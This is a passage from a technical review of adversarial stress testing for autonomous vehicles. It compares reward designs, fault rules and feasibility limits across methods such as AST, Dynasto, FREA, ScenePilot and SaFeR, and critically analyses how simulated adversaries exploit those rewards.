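Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to a possible fault in the driving software. The other 15 show the limits of measuring novelty by distance. If a pedestrian approaches the same stopped car along a path 2 metres to one side, the difference earns a bonus even though the engineers have seen this failure before. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019), in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, also found more varied failures at a crossing after adding knowledge of driving to the reward.

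In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues changed the reward to account for whether the car was to blame. They used the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to classify the car's behaviour at each step as proper or improper, and counted a collision as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeded a chosen threshold. They trained one adversary with this reward and one with the usual reward, drew 1,000 action sequences from each, and kept those that ended in a collision.

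With the usual reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, the car did not stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

This is good evidence that the adversary learned the behavior the reward favors, but weaker evidence that the failures were useful, because both the reward and the score were based on the same RSS rules. The adversary also controls the sensor errors, which caused the car's failure to stop. It can therefore make the car behave improperly by corrupting its sensor readings, and only the penalty for improbable errors discourages this.

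The preprint's formula for the RSS reward has a sign that works against its purpose. For a run without a qualifying failure, it gives

−α − β × (share of improper steps)

so the adversary loses more when the car behaves worse. Corso and colleagues write that runs with more improper behaviour are more likely to end in a collision, so the formula should favour them. The usual reward subtracts distance at this point, which is correct because the adversary should reduce the distance. The share of improper steps should grow instead, and the term needs a plus sign. The error does not change which failure scores best, but it would steer the adversary the wrong way until it found one. The experiment came out as intended, so the code may have had the right sign.

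### Probable according to whom

The probability measures only how likely the adversary's behaviour is. Even a perfect traffic model would assign a high probability to some crashes in which the ego vehicle did nothing wrong.

Lee and colleagues propose differential stress testing as a partial remedy. The adversary controls two copies of the simulation, one running the new system and one running an older system, and receives the highest reward when only the new system fails. If the older system does not fail, the new system's failure was probably avoidable. The method does not work for faults that both systems share.

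The ranking also depends on the assumed probabilities. Suppose either of two events would cause a collision: the pedestrian accelerates sideways at 0.6 metres per second squared for one step, or the car's estimate of the pedestrian's position is wrong by 1.5 metres once. With the variances from the crossing study, 0.01 for sideways acceleration and 0.1 for sensor errors, the log-probability falls by 18 for the acceleration and by 11.25 for the sensor error, so the sensor error is about 850 times as likely. If the tester doubles the standard deviation of the acceleration, the log-probability falls by only 4.5 for the acceleration, which makes it about 850 times as likely as the sensor error. The engineers would then investigate the pedestrian's movement instead of the sensor error.

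Koren and colleagues assumed the values in their pedestrian model. They acknowledge that real pedestrians' behavior depends on the car's position and their own attentiveness, and they leave a better model to later work. A simulated pedestrian who holds course on average has no tendency to avoid a car, which makes collisions caused by walking into one look more probable than they are.

Even the aircraft model, which comes from recorded flights, can conflict with expert judgement. Lee and colleagues describe one near collision, with a fast turn and descent, as very unlikely in operation. Its probability density under the model is about twelve times that of the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay. The densities are not strictly comparable because the encounters differ in length and starting conditions, but a tester could not have used density alone to decide which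 encounter to take seriously.

### Searching without the distance term

The penalty for improbable actions can also hinder the search. Koren and Kochenderfer note that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely actions, so the adversary accumulates penalties on the way to a failure and learns to behave normally instead. The distance term usually compensates for this, but a tester may not know a suitable distance for every kind of failure. Their go-explore method, described earlier, needs no distance term. It returns to a promising point by repeating the actions that led there.

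They compared it with tree search and a neural network on three versions of the crossing, running each method for 100 iterations. The easy version kept the distance term, and average behaviour by the pedestrian was enough to cause a crash. The medium and hard versions dropped that term, and a crash required unlikely actions. The hard version also had twice as many steps, each half as long.

| Version | Go-explore | Tree search | Neural network |
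|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Found a failure | Found a failure | Found the likeliest failure |
| Medium | Found a failure | Found the likeliest failure | Found none |
| Hard | Found a failure | Found none | Found none |

The method that was best at finding a failure was not the best at finding a probable one. Koren and Kochenderfer added a second stage to find more probable failures. It trains a neural network from a point near the end of a failure already found, then moves the starting point back step by step, so the network can replace unlikely actions with likelier ones. This improved the result of every method that had found a failure.

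The easy version also helps check AST's claim to find the most likely failure, because its best possible total reward is known to be zero. None of the three methods came close to zero in the first stage, but tree search and the neural network did with the second stage. In most tests nobody knows the best total, so "the most likely failure" normally means the likeliest one the search found.

### Critical states from experts

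Some simulators offer the adversary only a short menu of actions, such as changing lane or braking, and there may be no good model of how often drivers choose each one. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, replace the probability term with human judgement. People label moments from simulated runs as dangerous or safe. A neural network learns from these labels and returns an average danger score μ and a variance σ² that shows how uncertain it is. The reward per step is

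(1 − σ²) × β × μ + σ² × h

where β is a weight and h is the distance from the ego vehicle to the car ahead in its lane. When the network is unsure, the distance counts for more. (As printed, a larger gap earns more, which is the opposite of what a search for danger needs.)

They tested a learned controller on a three-lane highway in HighwayEnv, where the adversary chose the actions of the eight nearest cars. In one of two starting situations, the median share of steps that violated RSS rose from 21% with the distance reward to 32% with the human labels, and it also rose in the other. A reward based on the controller's own estimates of how much its choice of action mattered made little difference.

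The reward probably explains the improvement. A collision earns 0, a run without one earns minus infinity, and each dangerous step before the collision earns a positive amount. The best plan is to keep the situation dangerous for as long as possible and cause the crash at the end. This produces runs with many violations, as Du and Driggs-Campbell wanted, but the adversary no longer has any reason to prefer probable behaviour. The labels also don't identify which car made a moment dangerous.

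### A commercial truck

Most of this work tested simple driving models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied AST to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With random errors, the planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1%, so often that its failures are easy to find.

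Adaptive stress testing (AST) has been compared with diffusion-based failure sampling, a method from *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) that aims to draw many failures in proportion to their probability instead of finding the single most likely one. The method starts with random disturbances, keeps those that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on them, and repeats the process with samples from the model. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that a simpler sampler can misrepresent the range of failures. In one scenario, the simpler sampler drew too many examples of a rare type and too few of others.

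| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | not applicable |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

AST found collisions far more often than diffusion-based sampling did, at about 2 cents of computing each compared with 52 cents. But its collisions followed a single pattern and were much less probable, although AST is supposed to maximise probability. The failures from diffusion-based sampling scored higher on AST's own reward, so AST's search had not converged.

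The penalty for runs without a collision may be part of the reason. In theory its size doesn't matter once it is large enough. In a preliminary comparison, however, raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 72% to 96% but lowered the average log-probability from −2,124 to −5,360. The learning algorithm keeps some randomness in its actions, so under a heavy penalty the adversary may add larger errors than necessary to make a collision more certain. Warner and colleagues also noticed that the adversary first shifted the perceived position to the right, although only a shift to the left helped to cause the collision. They attribute this to the adversary trying to maximise reward, but under their noise model unnecessary errors normally reduce the reward, which again suggests that it had not finished learning.

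Warner and colleagues set the standard deviation of the truck's sensor error along the road to 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle, rather than measuring the real errors. They treat this value as the largest error a sensor may have under a safety requirement. This sensibly avoids guessing at real probabilities, but it means the search finds the most likely failure for a sensor that barely meets the requirement, which may differ from the most likely failure on the road.

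They also asked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling. They classed four as unavoidable because the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) exceeded 7 metres per second squared, the truck's braking limit, and attributed the other five to the planner. On average, DRAC passed this limit 0.23 seconds before impact, but time to collision had already dropped below 1.5 seconds about 2.2 seconds before impact. The truck might therefore have avoided some of the four "unavoidable" collisions by braking earlier.

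## Fault: paying only for collisions the tested car should have prevented

A probable crash can still happen without the ego vehicle doing anything wrong. Some designers therefore make the reward depend on fault, as Corso and colleagues did when they added RSS to adaptive stress testing. They need a rule that a program can apply to a recorded run. The rule sets out what each road user has to do, and a road user is at fault if breaking the rule led to the collision. Whether a road user is at fault therefore always depends on which rule is used.

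The car that strikes another is not always at fault, since the car in front may have caused a rear-end crash by swerving into the gap. Fault can also differ from legal liability, which courts and insurers work out after a crash and may divide between drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as one interpretation of the legal duty of care. Fault is also different from avoidability. A car that follows 1 metre behind another at 25 metres per second may be unable to avoid a collision once the car ahead brakes, but it is still at fault for following so closely. A careful driver can also often avoid a collision that would have been someone else's fault.

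### One cut-in, different verdicts

Rules for assigning fault disagree most about a rear-end crash after an unsafe cut-in. For example, the ego vehicle is driving at 25 metres per second when the adversary cuts in 10 metres ahead, travelling at a constant 20 metres per second. The ego vehicle does not brake and hits the adversary two seconds later. The adversary left far too little room, but the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash by immediately braking at only 1.25 metres per second squared.

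*AuthSim* assigns fault by who struck whom, so the tested car is at fault if it hits another vehicle. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, has a similar rule, under which a car that drives into the one ahead is at fault and a car struck from behind is not, unless it was changing lanes.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, rewarded an adversary for crashes that were the ego vehicle's responsibility. Their program assigns responsibility based only on the moment before impact. If the adversary cuts in front of the ego vehicle and neither car is on a lane marking by that moment, the ego vehicle is responsible because it is the rear car. Under the full RSS rules described earlier, the adversary would be responsible, because the gap was already too short when it cut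 in.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval requirements for automated lane-keeping systems. The system must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in and holds its speed if, as that car enters the lane,

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and TTC is in seconds. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. This is the time to brake from the section on safety metrics, with braking at 6 metres per second squared and 0.35 seconds to spare. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the limit is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 metres. The cut-in at 10 metres has a TTC of 2 seconds, so a system that crashed here would fail the requirement, whoever was to blame.

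### Dynasto's rules

Humeniuk and colleagues designed Dynasto to discourage reward hacking, and they would discard this crash. Their starting point is ISO 34502, an international standard that lists 24 critical highway scenarios. They selected four in which the adversary starts the manoeuvre, and wrote rules for them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. After a collision, a program checks whether any of these statements was true at some time during the run:

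- **Unsafe cut-in:** the adversary moved into the ego vehicle's lane, ahead of it, with less than the safe distance between them.
- **Unsafe braking:** the adversary braked ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane with less than the safe distance between them.
- **Rear hit:** the adversary accelerated behind the ego vehicle in the same lane.

The failure is invalid if any statement is true, and valid otherwise. Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios they had labelled by hand.

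For a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f, the safe distance in metres is

d_safe = v_r² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f) + v_r ρ + d_min

Unlike the RSS distance, this distance assumes the rear car does not accelerate during its response time ρ, and adds a minimum gap d_min. The braking rates b_r and b_f are both 5 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.2 seconds and d_min is 5 metres. At the speeds in the example, the distance is 62.5 − 40 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres, so the cut-in at 10 metres is 22.5 metres too close.

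For cars in different lanes, the program uses a sideways distance based on Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*. The printed formula puts the minimum gap inside a denominator, which gives a negative distance with the stated values, so no sideways approach would count as unsafe. Moving the minimum gap outside the denominator gives about 2 metres for a car with no sideways speed, which is probably what the code computes. Reimann and colleagues use RSS distances only to define danger and deliberately leave out responsibility, so Humeniuk and colleagues make a much stronger claim when they use distances of this kind to decide who is at fault.

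### What an invalid crash costs

As in the earlier hovering example, an adversary at half the safe distance earns a reward of 0.5 per step. A valid failure adds 30. An invalid failure subtracts a fifth of the distance, in metres, by which the adversary was short of the safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. The cut-in at 10 metres was 22.5 metres short, so its penalty is 22.5/5 = 4.5.

Ten steps at half the safe distance earn 5 points, which more than repays this penalty. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from a recorded run. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the choices compare as follows:

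| Behaviour | Reward for closeness | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid failure after 10 steps | 4.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Hovering at half the safe distance for 40 steps | 8.7 | 0 | 8.7 |
| Invalid failure after 10 steps | 4.0 | −2.7 | 1.3 |
| Staying outside the safe distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fully trained adversary would avoid the invalid failure, because hovering scores higher and a valid failure scores far higher. But early in training, or against an ego vehicle that rarely fails in a valid way, an approach that ends in an invalid crash still scores higher than keeping away. The program discards invalid failures, so the harm is mostly wasted tests.

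The penalty as printed can become a bonus. The rear-hit rule has no distance condition, so a collision is invalid even if the adversary began accelerating from far behind. If it began 40 metres back, with both cars at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres and the "penalty" is −(10 − 40)/5 = +6. The text describes this term as a penalty for violating the safe distance, so the code may set positive values to zero.

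Other designs leave less room for this. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) gives its adversaries 10 points for a collision and subtracts 10.5 for any lane change or for acceleration above a threshold, so the penalty for one forbidden action exceeds the reward for a crash. *KG-ASG* (2026) rejects any scenario that breaks its rules instead of penalizing it.

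### What Dynasto found

Humeniuk and colleagues tested two controllers in HighwayEnv. One had learned to drive alongside a single ordinary car and the other alongside four defensive cars. Each method had 4,000 evaluations (the paper also calls them "steps") and ran at least ten times. Dynasto used 3,000 evaluations to train the adversary and 1,000 for the genetic search over starting conditions.

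On both controllers, a genetic search over fixed sequences of actions found more valid failures than random actions did. It also beat Doreste and colleagues' adversary, even though that adversary can respond to the ego vehicle at every step. Humeniuk and colleagues think this is because the adversary's reward promotes all collisions. Cutting in at 10 metres is an easy way to cause a collision, and giving the full bonus for it does little to steer the adversary towards valid failures. A fixed sequence cannot adapt during a run, but the search can keep the sequences that happen to produce valid failures.

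The learner rewarded only for valid failures did better than the genetic search, which suggests that reacting to the ego vehicle helps when the reward is right. However, counting valid failures favours methods that optimise for the same rule. The paper's summary reports a further gain of 60% to 70% from searching over starting conditions, but the gain was about 78% in one comparison on the second controller.

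On the second controller, the genetic search over starting conditions found 31% more failures than random starting conditions did, but the number of distinct failure patterns did not differ significantly. Many of the extra failures were therefore probably further examples of patterns that random starting conditions would also have revealed.

To count patterns, Humeniuk and colleagues first removed near-duplicates by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before each crash. They then turned each run into a list of event codes. In the list 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999, for example, the adversary cuts in (6), slows down ahead of the ego vehicle for two steps (7) and is in a collision (999), with nothing notable in the steps marked 0. They measured the difference between two runs as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn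 one list into the other. A program then linked each run to the runs most similar to it and grouped runs that had many links to each other and few to runs outside the group.

In some of the roughly 12 patterns per controller, the ego vehicle changes lanes into a car beside it, or merges so closely ahead of the adversary that the adversary hits it from behind. In others, it fails to brake for a slowing car, or copies the adversary's lane change and hits its side. In one pattern, unique to the second controller, it first moves to avoid the adversary and then changes lanes into it.

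Engineers can review 12 patterns much more easily than 200 recordings, but the number 12 depends partly on the grouping settings. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned these settings to match about 100 scenarios that they had sorted into seven groups. Uneventful steps also count towards the difference between two runs, so the same mistake can be counted as a different pattern if it happens after five more seconds or steps of uneventful driving.

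### Staying just inside the rule

An adversary can exploit a fault rule by staying just within its limits. When both cars drive at 25 metres per second, Dynasto's safe distance is only 10 metres, or 0.4 seconds of driving. The adversary can cut in 10.5 metres ahead and then brake at 5 metres per second squared. An ego vehicle that responds within 0.2 seconds and brakes equally hard uses up 5 metres of the gap and avoids a collision. One that needs half a second would use up 12.5 metres and crash, which counts as a valid failure. If the adversary is driving faster, at 29 metres per second, the formula gives a safe distance of −11.6 metres, so the adversary may cut in at any distance.

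The boundary also depends on the assumed response time and braking. Humeniuk and colleagues chose 0.2 seconds because a market-research article puts the expected response time of automated cars at about 0.1 seconds. The table applies their formula to cars that cut in at 20 metres per second ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 25.

| Assumptions | Safe distance | Cut-in at 30 m | Cut-in at 40 m |
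|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 32.5 m | invalid | valid |
| Response time of 0.6 seconds | 42.5 m | invalid | invalid |
| Both cars can brake at 8 m/s² | 24.1 m | valid | valid |
| Ego vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s² | 48.1 m | invalid | invalid |

Oddly, under the last row, more crashes count as the adversary's fault when the ego vehicle has weaker brakes, because it then needs a longer safe distance.

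Xiao and colleagues, whose test combines fault with avoidability, found a similar effect when they changed their model of a careful driver. Of the same set of crashes, 79.7% counted against the ego vehicle under one model, 88.7% under another and 97.1% under a third based on RSS. Only 73.8% counted against it under all three. The models differ mainly in how hard and how soon the careful driver brakes, and reporting only one figure hides that choice.

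A search over starting conditions can also get around Dynasto's rules, because they cover only what the adversary does after the run begins. The paper gives the range for the adversary's starting position as 395 to 364 metres, but 395 is probably a misprint for 295, the value used in training. The ego vehicle can start anywhere up to 304 metres. The search could then place the ego vehicle, travelling at 29 metres per second, only 8 metres behind an adversary travelling at 20 metres per second in the same lane. To avoid a crash by braking, the ego vehicle would need to brake harder than the 5 metres per second squared that the safe-distance formula assumes. If the adversary holds its speed, none of the three statements is true and the crash counts as valid.

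Reimann and colleagues had run into this problem with recorded traffic. Their early formulas were trivially true for recordings that began in danger, so they required each scenario to start with a period free of hazards. Dynasto's rules have no such requirement. Humeniuk and colleagues watched representative recordings and judged the failures valid, so the problem may be small. But the search over starting conditions also produced the 60% to 70% gain.

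Zhang and colleagues' results contain a clearer sign of gaming. Their adversary earns 1 point if the ego vehicle is at fault and doesn't try to avoid the crash, and 0.5 if it is at fault but does try. The adversary loses 0.5 if another car is at fault but tried to avoid the crash, 1 if the ego vehicle gets away, and 0.05 at every step. In a million runs with ten cars on the road, the adversary raised the number of crashes that were the ego vehicle's fault from 51 to 1,172. However, in another 657 crashes, the other car was at fault despite trying to avoid the collision, and the adversary was that car in 656 of them. This is probably because the penalty for such a crash is the same as for ten more steps of driving and half that for letting the ego vehicle escape, so the adversary can lose less by crashing than by continuing an unpromising run.

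Several adversaries can also cause a collision together without any of them breaking a rule. Against one planner on a merging road, Liu and colleagues raised the success rate from 20% with one adversary to 77% with two. They regard this cooperation as a strength because the ego vehicle clearly makes the mistake in the examples they show. But their rule applies to each adversary separately, so it would also allow several cars to trap the ego vehicle through small changes of speed.

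### Dangers that the rules discard

In ordinary simulated traffic, a fault label mostly removes collisions that should not count against the tested car. *AETHER* (2026), a test environment for driving software, compares replayed cars, which cannot react, with cars that can. Of 200 collisions with replayed cars in which the ego vehicle was not at fault, 98% were rear-end, and the ego vehicle had braked hard shortly beforehand in only 6%. With reactive cars in the same scenes, the rate of not-at-fault collisions fell sharply for all four driving systems, while the rate of at-fault collisions showed no clear change. The label had therefore separated out most of the crashes caused by unresponsive traffic. No adversary took part, though, so probably few of these crashes were borderline under the fault rule.

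Strict rules can make adversarial tests miss defects in the tested car. At the speeds in the example, Dynasto discards every crash after a cut-in at less than 32.5 metres, while the United Nations rule requires the system to cope with any cut-in beyond 3.8 metres. An ego vehicle that never brakes for a car 10 metres ahead has a serious defect that engineers would want to know about, even though the other driver behaved badly. Liu and colleagues' ban on lane changes excludes even more, because it also rules out the harmless cut-in at 40 metres.

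The way Dynasto's rules are written also makes them reject some collisions that the ego vehicle caused. One unsafe cut-in early in a run makes any later collision invalid, even if the ego vehicle restored a safe gap and then drove into the adversary for an unrelated reason. Zhang and colleagues' program has the opposite weakness because it ignores everything before the last moment. The rear-hit rule can also invalidate a crash that the ego vehicle caused by merging just in front of an adversary that happened to be accelerating.

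Tailgating is the most worrying omission. Suppose the ego vehicle closes to 9 metres behind the adversary, with both travelling at 25 metres per second, and the adversary then brakes. The gap is below the safe distance of 10 metres, so the unsafe-braking rule applies and the program discards the crash, even though the ego vehicle made the gap too short. The United Nations rule avoids this by requiring the system not to hit a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car's own cut-in made the gap too short. A testing program could make the same exception by recording which car closed the gap.

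## Avoidability: keeping an escape open for the tested car

A fault rule is based on how each driver behaved, so it can discard a crash that the ego vehicle could easily have avoided, such as the one after the cut-in at 10 metres. Some designers ignore conduct and allow the adversary any manoeuvre that the ego vehicle can escape. They then have to decide whether an escape counts whenever the car is physically capable of it, or only when a competent driver would manage it in time.

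### The largest feasible region

The largest feasible region is the set of all states from which at least one driving policy can avoid a collision. To define it precisely, let h(s) be a number that is positive when state s breaks the safety rule, and zero or negative otherwise. The value of a state is

V(s) = min over policies π of [ max over times t of h(s_t) ]

where s_t are the states that follow from s when the ego vehicle drives by policy π. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a run, and the minimum picks the policy whose worst moment is mildest. If V(s) is zero or less, some policy stays safe throughout and s lies in the region. If it is positive, every policy fails.

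The calculation is simple in a single lane. Suppose the ego vehicle closes at speed v on a car that holds its speed, can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared, and cannot steer around it. Let h be minus the gap, so that it is positive only if the cars would overlap. Full braking leaves a smallest gap of d − v²/8, and no other policy does better, so

V = v²/8 − d

In the slow approach from the section on safety metrics, where a gap of 10 metres closes at 5 metres per second, V is 3.1 − 10 = −6.9, so the ego vehicle can escape with 6.9 metres to spare. In the fast approach, where a gap of 40 metres closes at 20 metres per second, V is 50 − 40 = +10, so braking cannot prevent the crash. If the ego vehicle can also steer into a free lane, the fast approach becomes avoidable.

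The value also depends on what the adversary does next. In the slow approach, the ego vehicle drives at 25 metres per second and the adversary drives ahead of it at 20. If the adversary also brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs 78 metres to stop and the adversary needs 50, so a gap of 10 metres is 18 metres too short. A tester therefore has to specify whether "avoidable" means avoidable given what the adversary did, or given the worst it could have done.

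Runs with one fixed ego policy reveal only some of the situations in which a collision is avoidable. A run without a crash proves that the collision was avoidable, but a crash doesn't prove that it was unavoidable, because a different policy might have prevented it. Suppose a controller never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared. When a gap of 10 metres closes at 8 metres per second, this controller needs 16 metres and crashes every time, although full braking would need only 8 metres.

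### Learning the region from recordings

In *FREA*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) estimate the region before they train the adversary. They collected 300,000 driving samples in the CARLA simulator. Two driving programs each supplied 100,000 in ordinary traffic, and one of them supplied another 100,000 while facing an unrestricted adversary. The safety function h is −1 when every other car is more than 0.1 metres away, and 18 otherwise.

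Two neural networks learn from these samples. One estimates Q(s, a), the worst future violation if the ego vehicle takes action a in state s and drives as well as possible afterwards. For each recorded step, training moves Q towards

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V(s′) }

where s′ is the next state and γ is 0.98. In this way, danger spreads back to the states that lead to it, as the value of a crash does in Q-learning. The other network estimates V(s). Its training penalises a value above Q nine times as heavily as a value below it, which pulls V towards the lowest Q among the recorded actions. The method can therefore combine good moves from different runs, but it has no direct evidence about an evasive manoeuvre that neither driving program tried.

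Chen and colleagues chose the constants 0.1 and 18 partly because earlier work had found that learning goes best when the average V is close to zero. An average near zero is a weak check on where the boundary lies. If the network returned only −1 and 18, the average would be zero when it classed about 5% of the samples as infeasible, whatever the true share. Training will also push the adversary towards any states in which the network wrongly predicts an escape.

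At each step, the adversary is rewarded for every metre it moves closer to a chosen point on the ego vehicle's route. It gains 15 points for coming within 2 metres of that point and loses 15 for hitting a car other than the ego vehicle. Hitting the ego vehicle earns nothing. If the ego vehicle is inside the region at both the current and next steps, training favours actions that increase this reward. Otherwise, it favours actions that lower V and so restore an escape.

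For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained an adversary on the same reward without any limit, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained another PPO adversary that lost up to 1 point for each step outside the region, but it could easily make up for this by reaching its goal, which earned 15 points. They also adapted KING, the gradient-based method described earlier, but ran it with different traffic and only in Town05, one of the two CARLA maps in the experiment.

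| Adversary | Collision rate, Town05 | Infeasible ratio, Town05 | Collision rate, Town02 | Infeasible ratio, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.67% | 65.97% | not run | not run |
| PPO, no limit | 37.5% | 35.56% | 30.0% | 51.18% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 11.25% | 34.92% | 24.29% | 45.36% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.10% | 5.71% | 27.18% |

The infeasible ratio is the share of moments, in runs that end in a collision, that fall outside the same learned region that guided the adversary. Even an avoidable collision has some such moments just before impact, so the ratio does not show how many crashes were unavoidable from the start.

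FREA made collisions much rarer in both towns. Compared with unrestricted PPO, it cut the infeasible ratio by 24 percentage points in Town02 but by only 4.5 in Town05. The reported collision rates imply at least 80 runs in Town05 and 70 in Town02. If there were no more runs than that, FREA caused four collisions in each town, too few for a reliable ratio.

A low collision rate is an odd goal for a method that looks for failures, but Chen and colleagues want near misses that the ego vehicle can survive. Their driving program, which serves as an expert in other research, survives most of them. PlanT, a learned planner, did worse. With FREA's adversaries in Town05, it crashed in 9% to 10% of runs, compared with 1% in ordinary traffic, and the rate hardly depended on which driving program the adversary had trained against. With unrestricted adversaries, it crashed in 45% or 61% of runs, depending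 on that program.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned region is unstable when they change the training settings, and they attribute this mainly to too little data. Their adversaries also break traffic rules. One crossed a solid yellow line to attack, another reversed to try again after the tested car evaded it, and others caused a traffic jam at a junction. The adversaries receive no map information, so they cannot learn to respect road markings.

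FREA also assesses the threat from each adversary separately, so, like Liu and colleagues' fault rule, it may allow two cars to trap the ego vehicle together if each blocks the escape that the other leaves open.

### Solvable by physics, but not by the tested car

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that FREA's region depends on the controller and so mixes the car's skill with the limits of physics. The region as defined doesn't depend on the controller, because the minimum is taken over all policies, but a region learned from two driving programs may. ScenePilot scores the car's skill and the physical limits separately, and looks for scenarios that are physically solvable but in which the tested car still fails.

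The physical score σ starts from the RSS safe distances, but omits the response time and assumes both cars brake as hard as they can. It compares these distances with the actual gaps along and across the road, and gives credit for the sideways distance the cars could gain before impact. A negative σ is meant to show that no combination of braking and steering can prevent a collision. But the formula as printed is also negative for a car 100 metres straight ahead with no sideways motion, because the two cars overlap sideways. The code presumably handles this case separately.

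The other score, Φ, is a neural network's estimate of the risk that the tested car will crash. Ruan and colleagues train the network with potential-based shaping, using 1/d as the potential, where d is the distance to the nearest adversary. They add 1/d back afterwards to recover the original scale. But the network's output cannot fall below zero, so the final score is at least 1/d, up to its cap of 1. If d is in metres, an adversary driving harmlessly 2 metres from the tested car produces a risk score of at least 0.5. The adversary maximises the sum of these scores, so it can again earn reward by hovering near the tested car.

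ScenePilot enforces the physical limit at each step. If σ is below a chosen margin now or at the next step, training favours actions that raise σ, and otherwise it favours actions that raise risk. A limit on the average σ would be too loose. If σ is 0.5 for 95 steps and −1 for the last five, the average is still 0.43, although the adversary has removed every escape before the crash. During training, Ruan and colleagues vary the margin from 0 to 0.35. Collisions occurred in 37.6% of runs with margins up to 0.1, and in 7% with margins from 0.3 to 0.35.

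They tested the method on SafeBench, a set of traffic situations in CARLA. On each route they trained an adversary for 3,000 runs, kept the ten most dangerous, and replayed these with three learned controllers. The controllers crashed in 89.3% of the replays, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the strongest earlier generator in the comparison.

These controllers, though, receive only the distance to the next point on their route, their speed, their turning rate, and whether there is a vehicle in front. A physically avoidable crash with a car from the side may show only that the controller couldn't see the car. When Ruan and colleagues generated a separate set of left-turn scenarios, CARLA's autopilot and two planners with a fuller view of traffic crashed in 11% to 16% of them. Those rates are still higher than the 0% to 9% that KING achieved against the same three systems.

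Retraining gives better evidence that the collisions were avoidable. One controller crashed in 85.4% of test runs on routes that Ruan and colleagues had held out. Its crash rate fell to 7.2% after further training on ScenePilot's scenarios and to 13.4% after training on ChatScene's, so a policy with the same poor perception could avoid most of these crashes. Long training can teach a car to avoid crashes by just stopping. Ruan and colleagues therefore selected versions that completed more than 30% of the route, although these could still stop halfway. Stopping probably explains little of the improvement, because an overall score that includes route completion also rose sharply.

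### Limits on generated motion

*SaFeR* uses a learned feasible region to limit an adversary controlled by a traffic model. Trained on recorded driving, the model predicts a car's next movement as one of 3,969 tokens, each combining an acceleration and a turning rate. Twice a second, SaFeR takes the 20 most probable tokens and discards those that would leave the tested car no escape. From the rest, it chooses the one that brings the cars closest together. If all 20 would leave no escape, it chooses the one with the lowest V.

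The evaluation uses two measures. The collision rate is how often the adversary causes a collision when the ego vehicle follows its recorded path without reacting. The solution rate is how often the scenario proves solvable when a planner drives the ego vehicle. The figures below are for recorded Waymo scenes.

| Method | Collision rate without reaction | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
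| SaFeR without the feasibility limit | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| ADV-BMT, a generator without such a limit | 91.5% | 32.4% |

A high solution rate means little without a high collision rate, since harmless scenarios are easy to solve. If both rates describe the same scenarios, at least 76.1 + 86.5 − 100 = 62.6% of SaFeR's scenarios are both dangerous to a car that does not react and solvable for the planner. Without the feasibility limit, that share cannot exceed 52.7%. The limit therefore increased the share of useful scenarios while slightly reducing collisions.

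When the planner avoids a crash, the crash was avoidable, but its failures are harder to interpret because another driver might have solved those scenarios. The planner also supplied some of the training data for the region, so SaFeR may favour scenarios that suit it. Because the planner solved 86.5% of the scenarios, a tester looking for faults in it would have at most 13.5% left to study.

### Scenarios a car can learn from

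Avoidability is also useful when the same scenarios train the ego vehicle. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that a car can't learn good actions from bad ones in an unsolvable scenario, because it receives a large penalty whatever it does, and that it may become overly cautious. They call a scenario learnable if it is solvable and hard enough for the car's current ability.

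They call a scenario solvable if at least one policy can succeed in it, which matches the largest feasible region. In practice they test a single policy, a rule-based expert that knows how the other cars will move. The expert must avoid a collision and complete enough of its route. This test is sometimes too lenient, because the expert can brake before an adversary begins to cut in, whereas a car with ordinary sensors would have to wait for the first sign of movement. It can also be too strict, because the expert follows fixed rules and may miss an escape.

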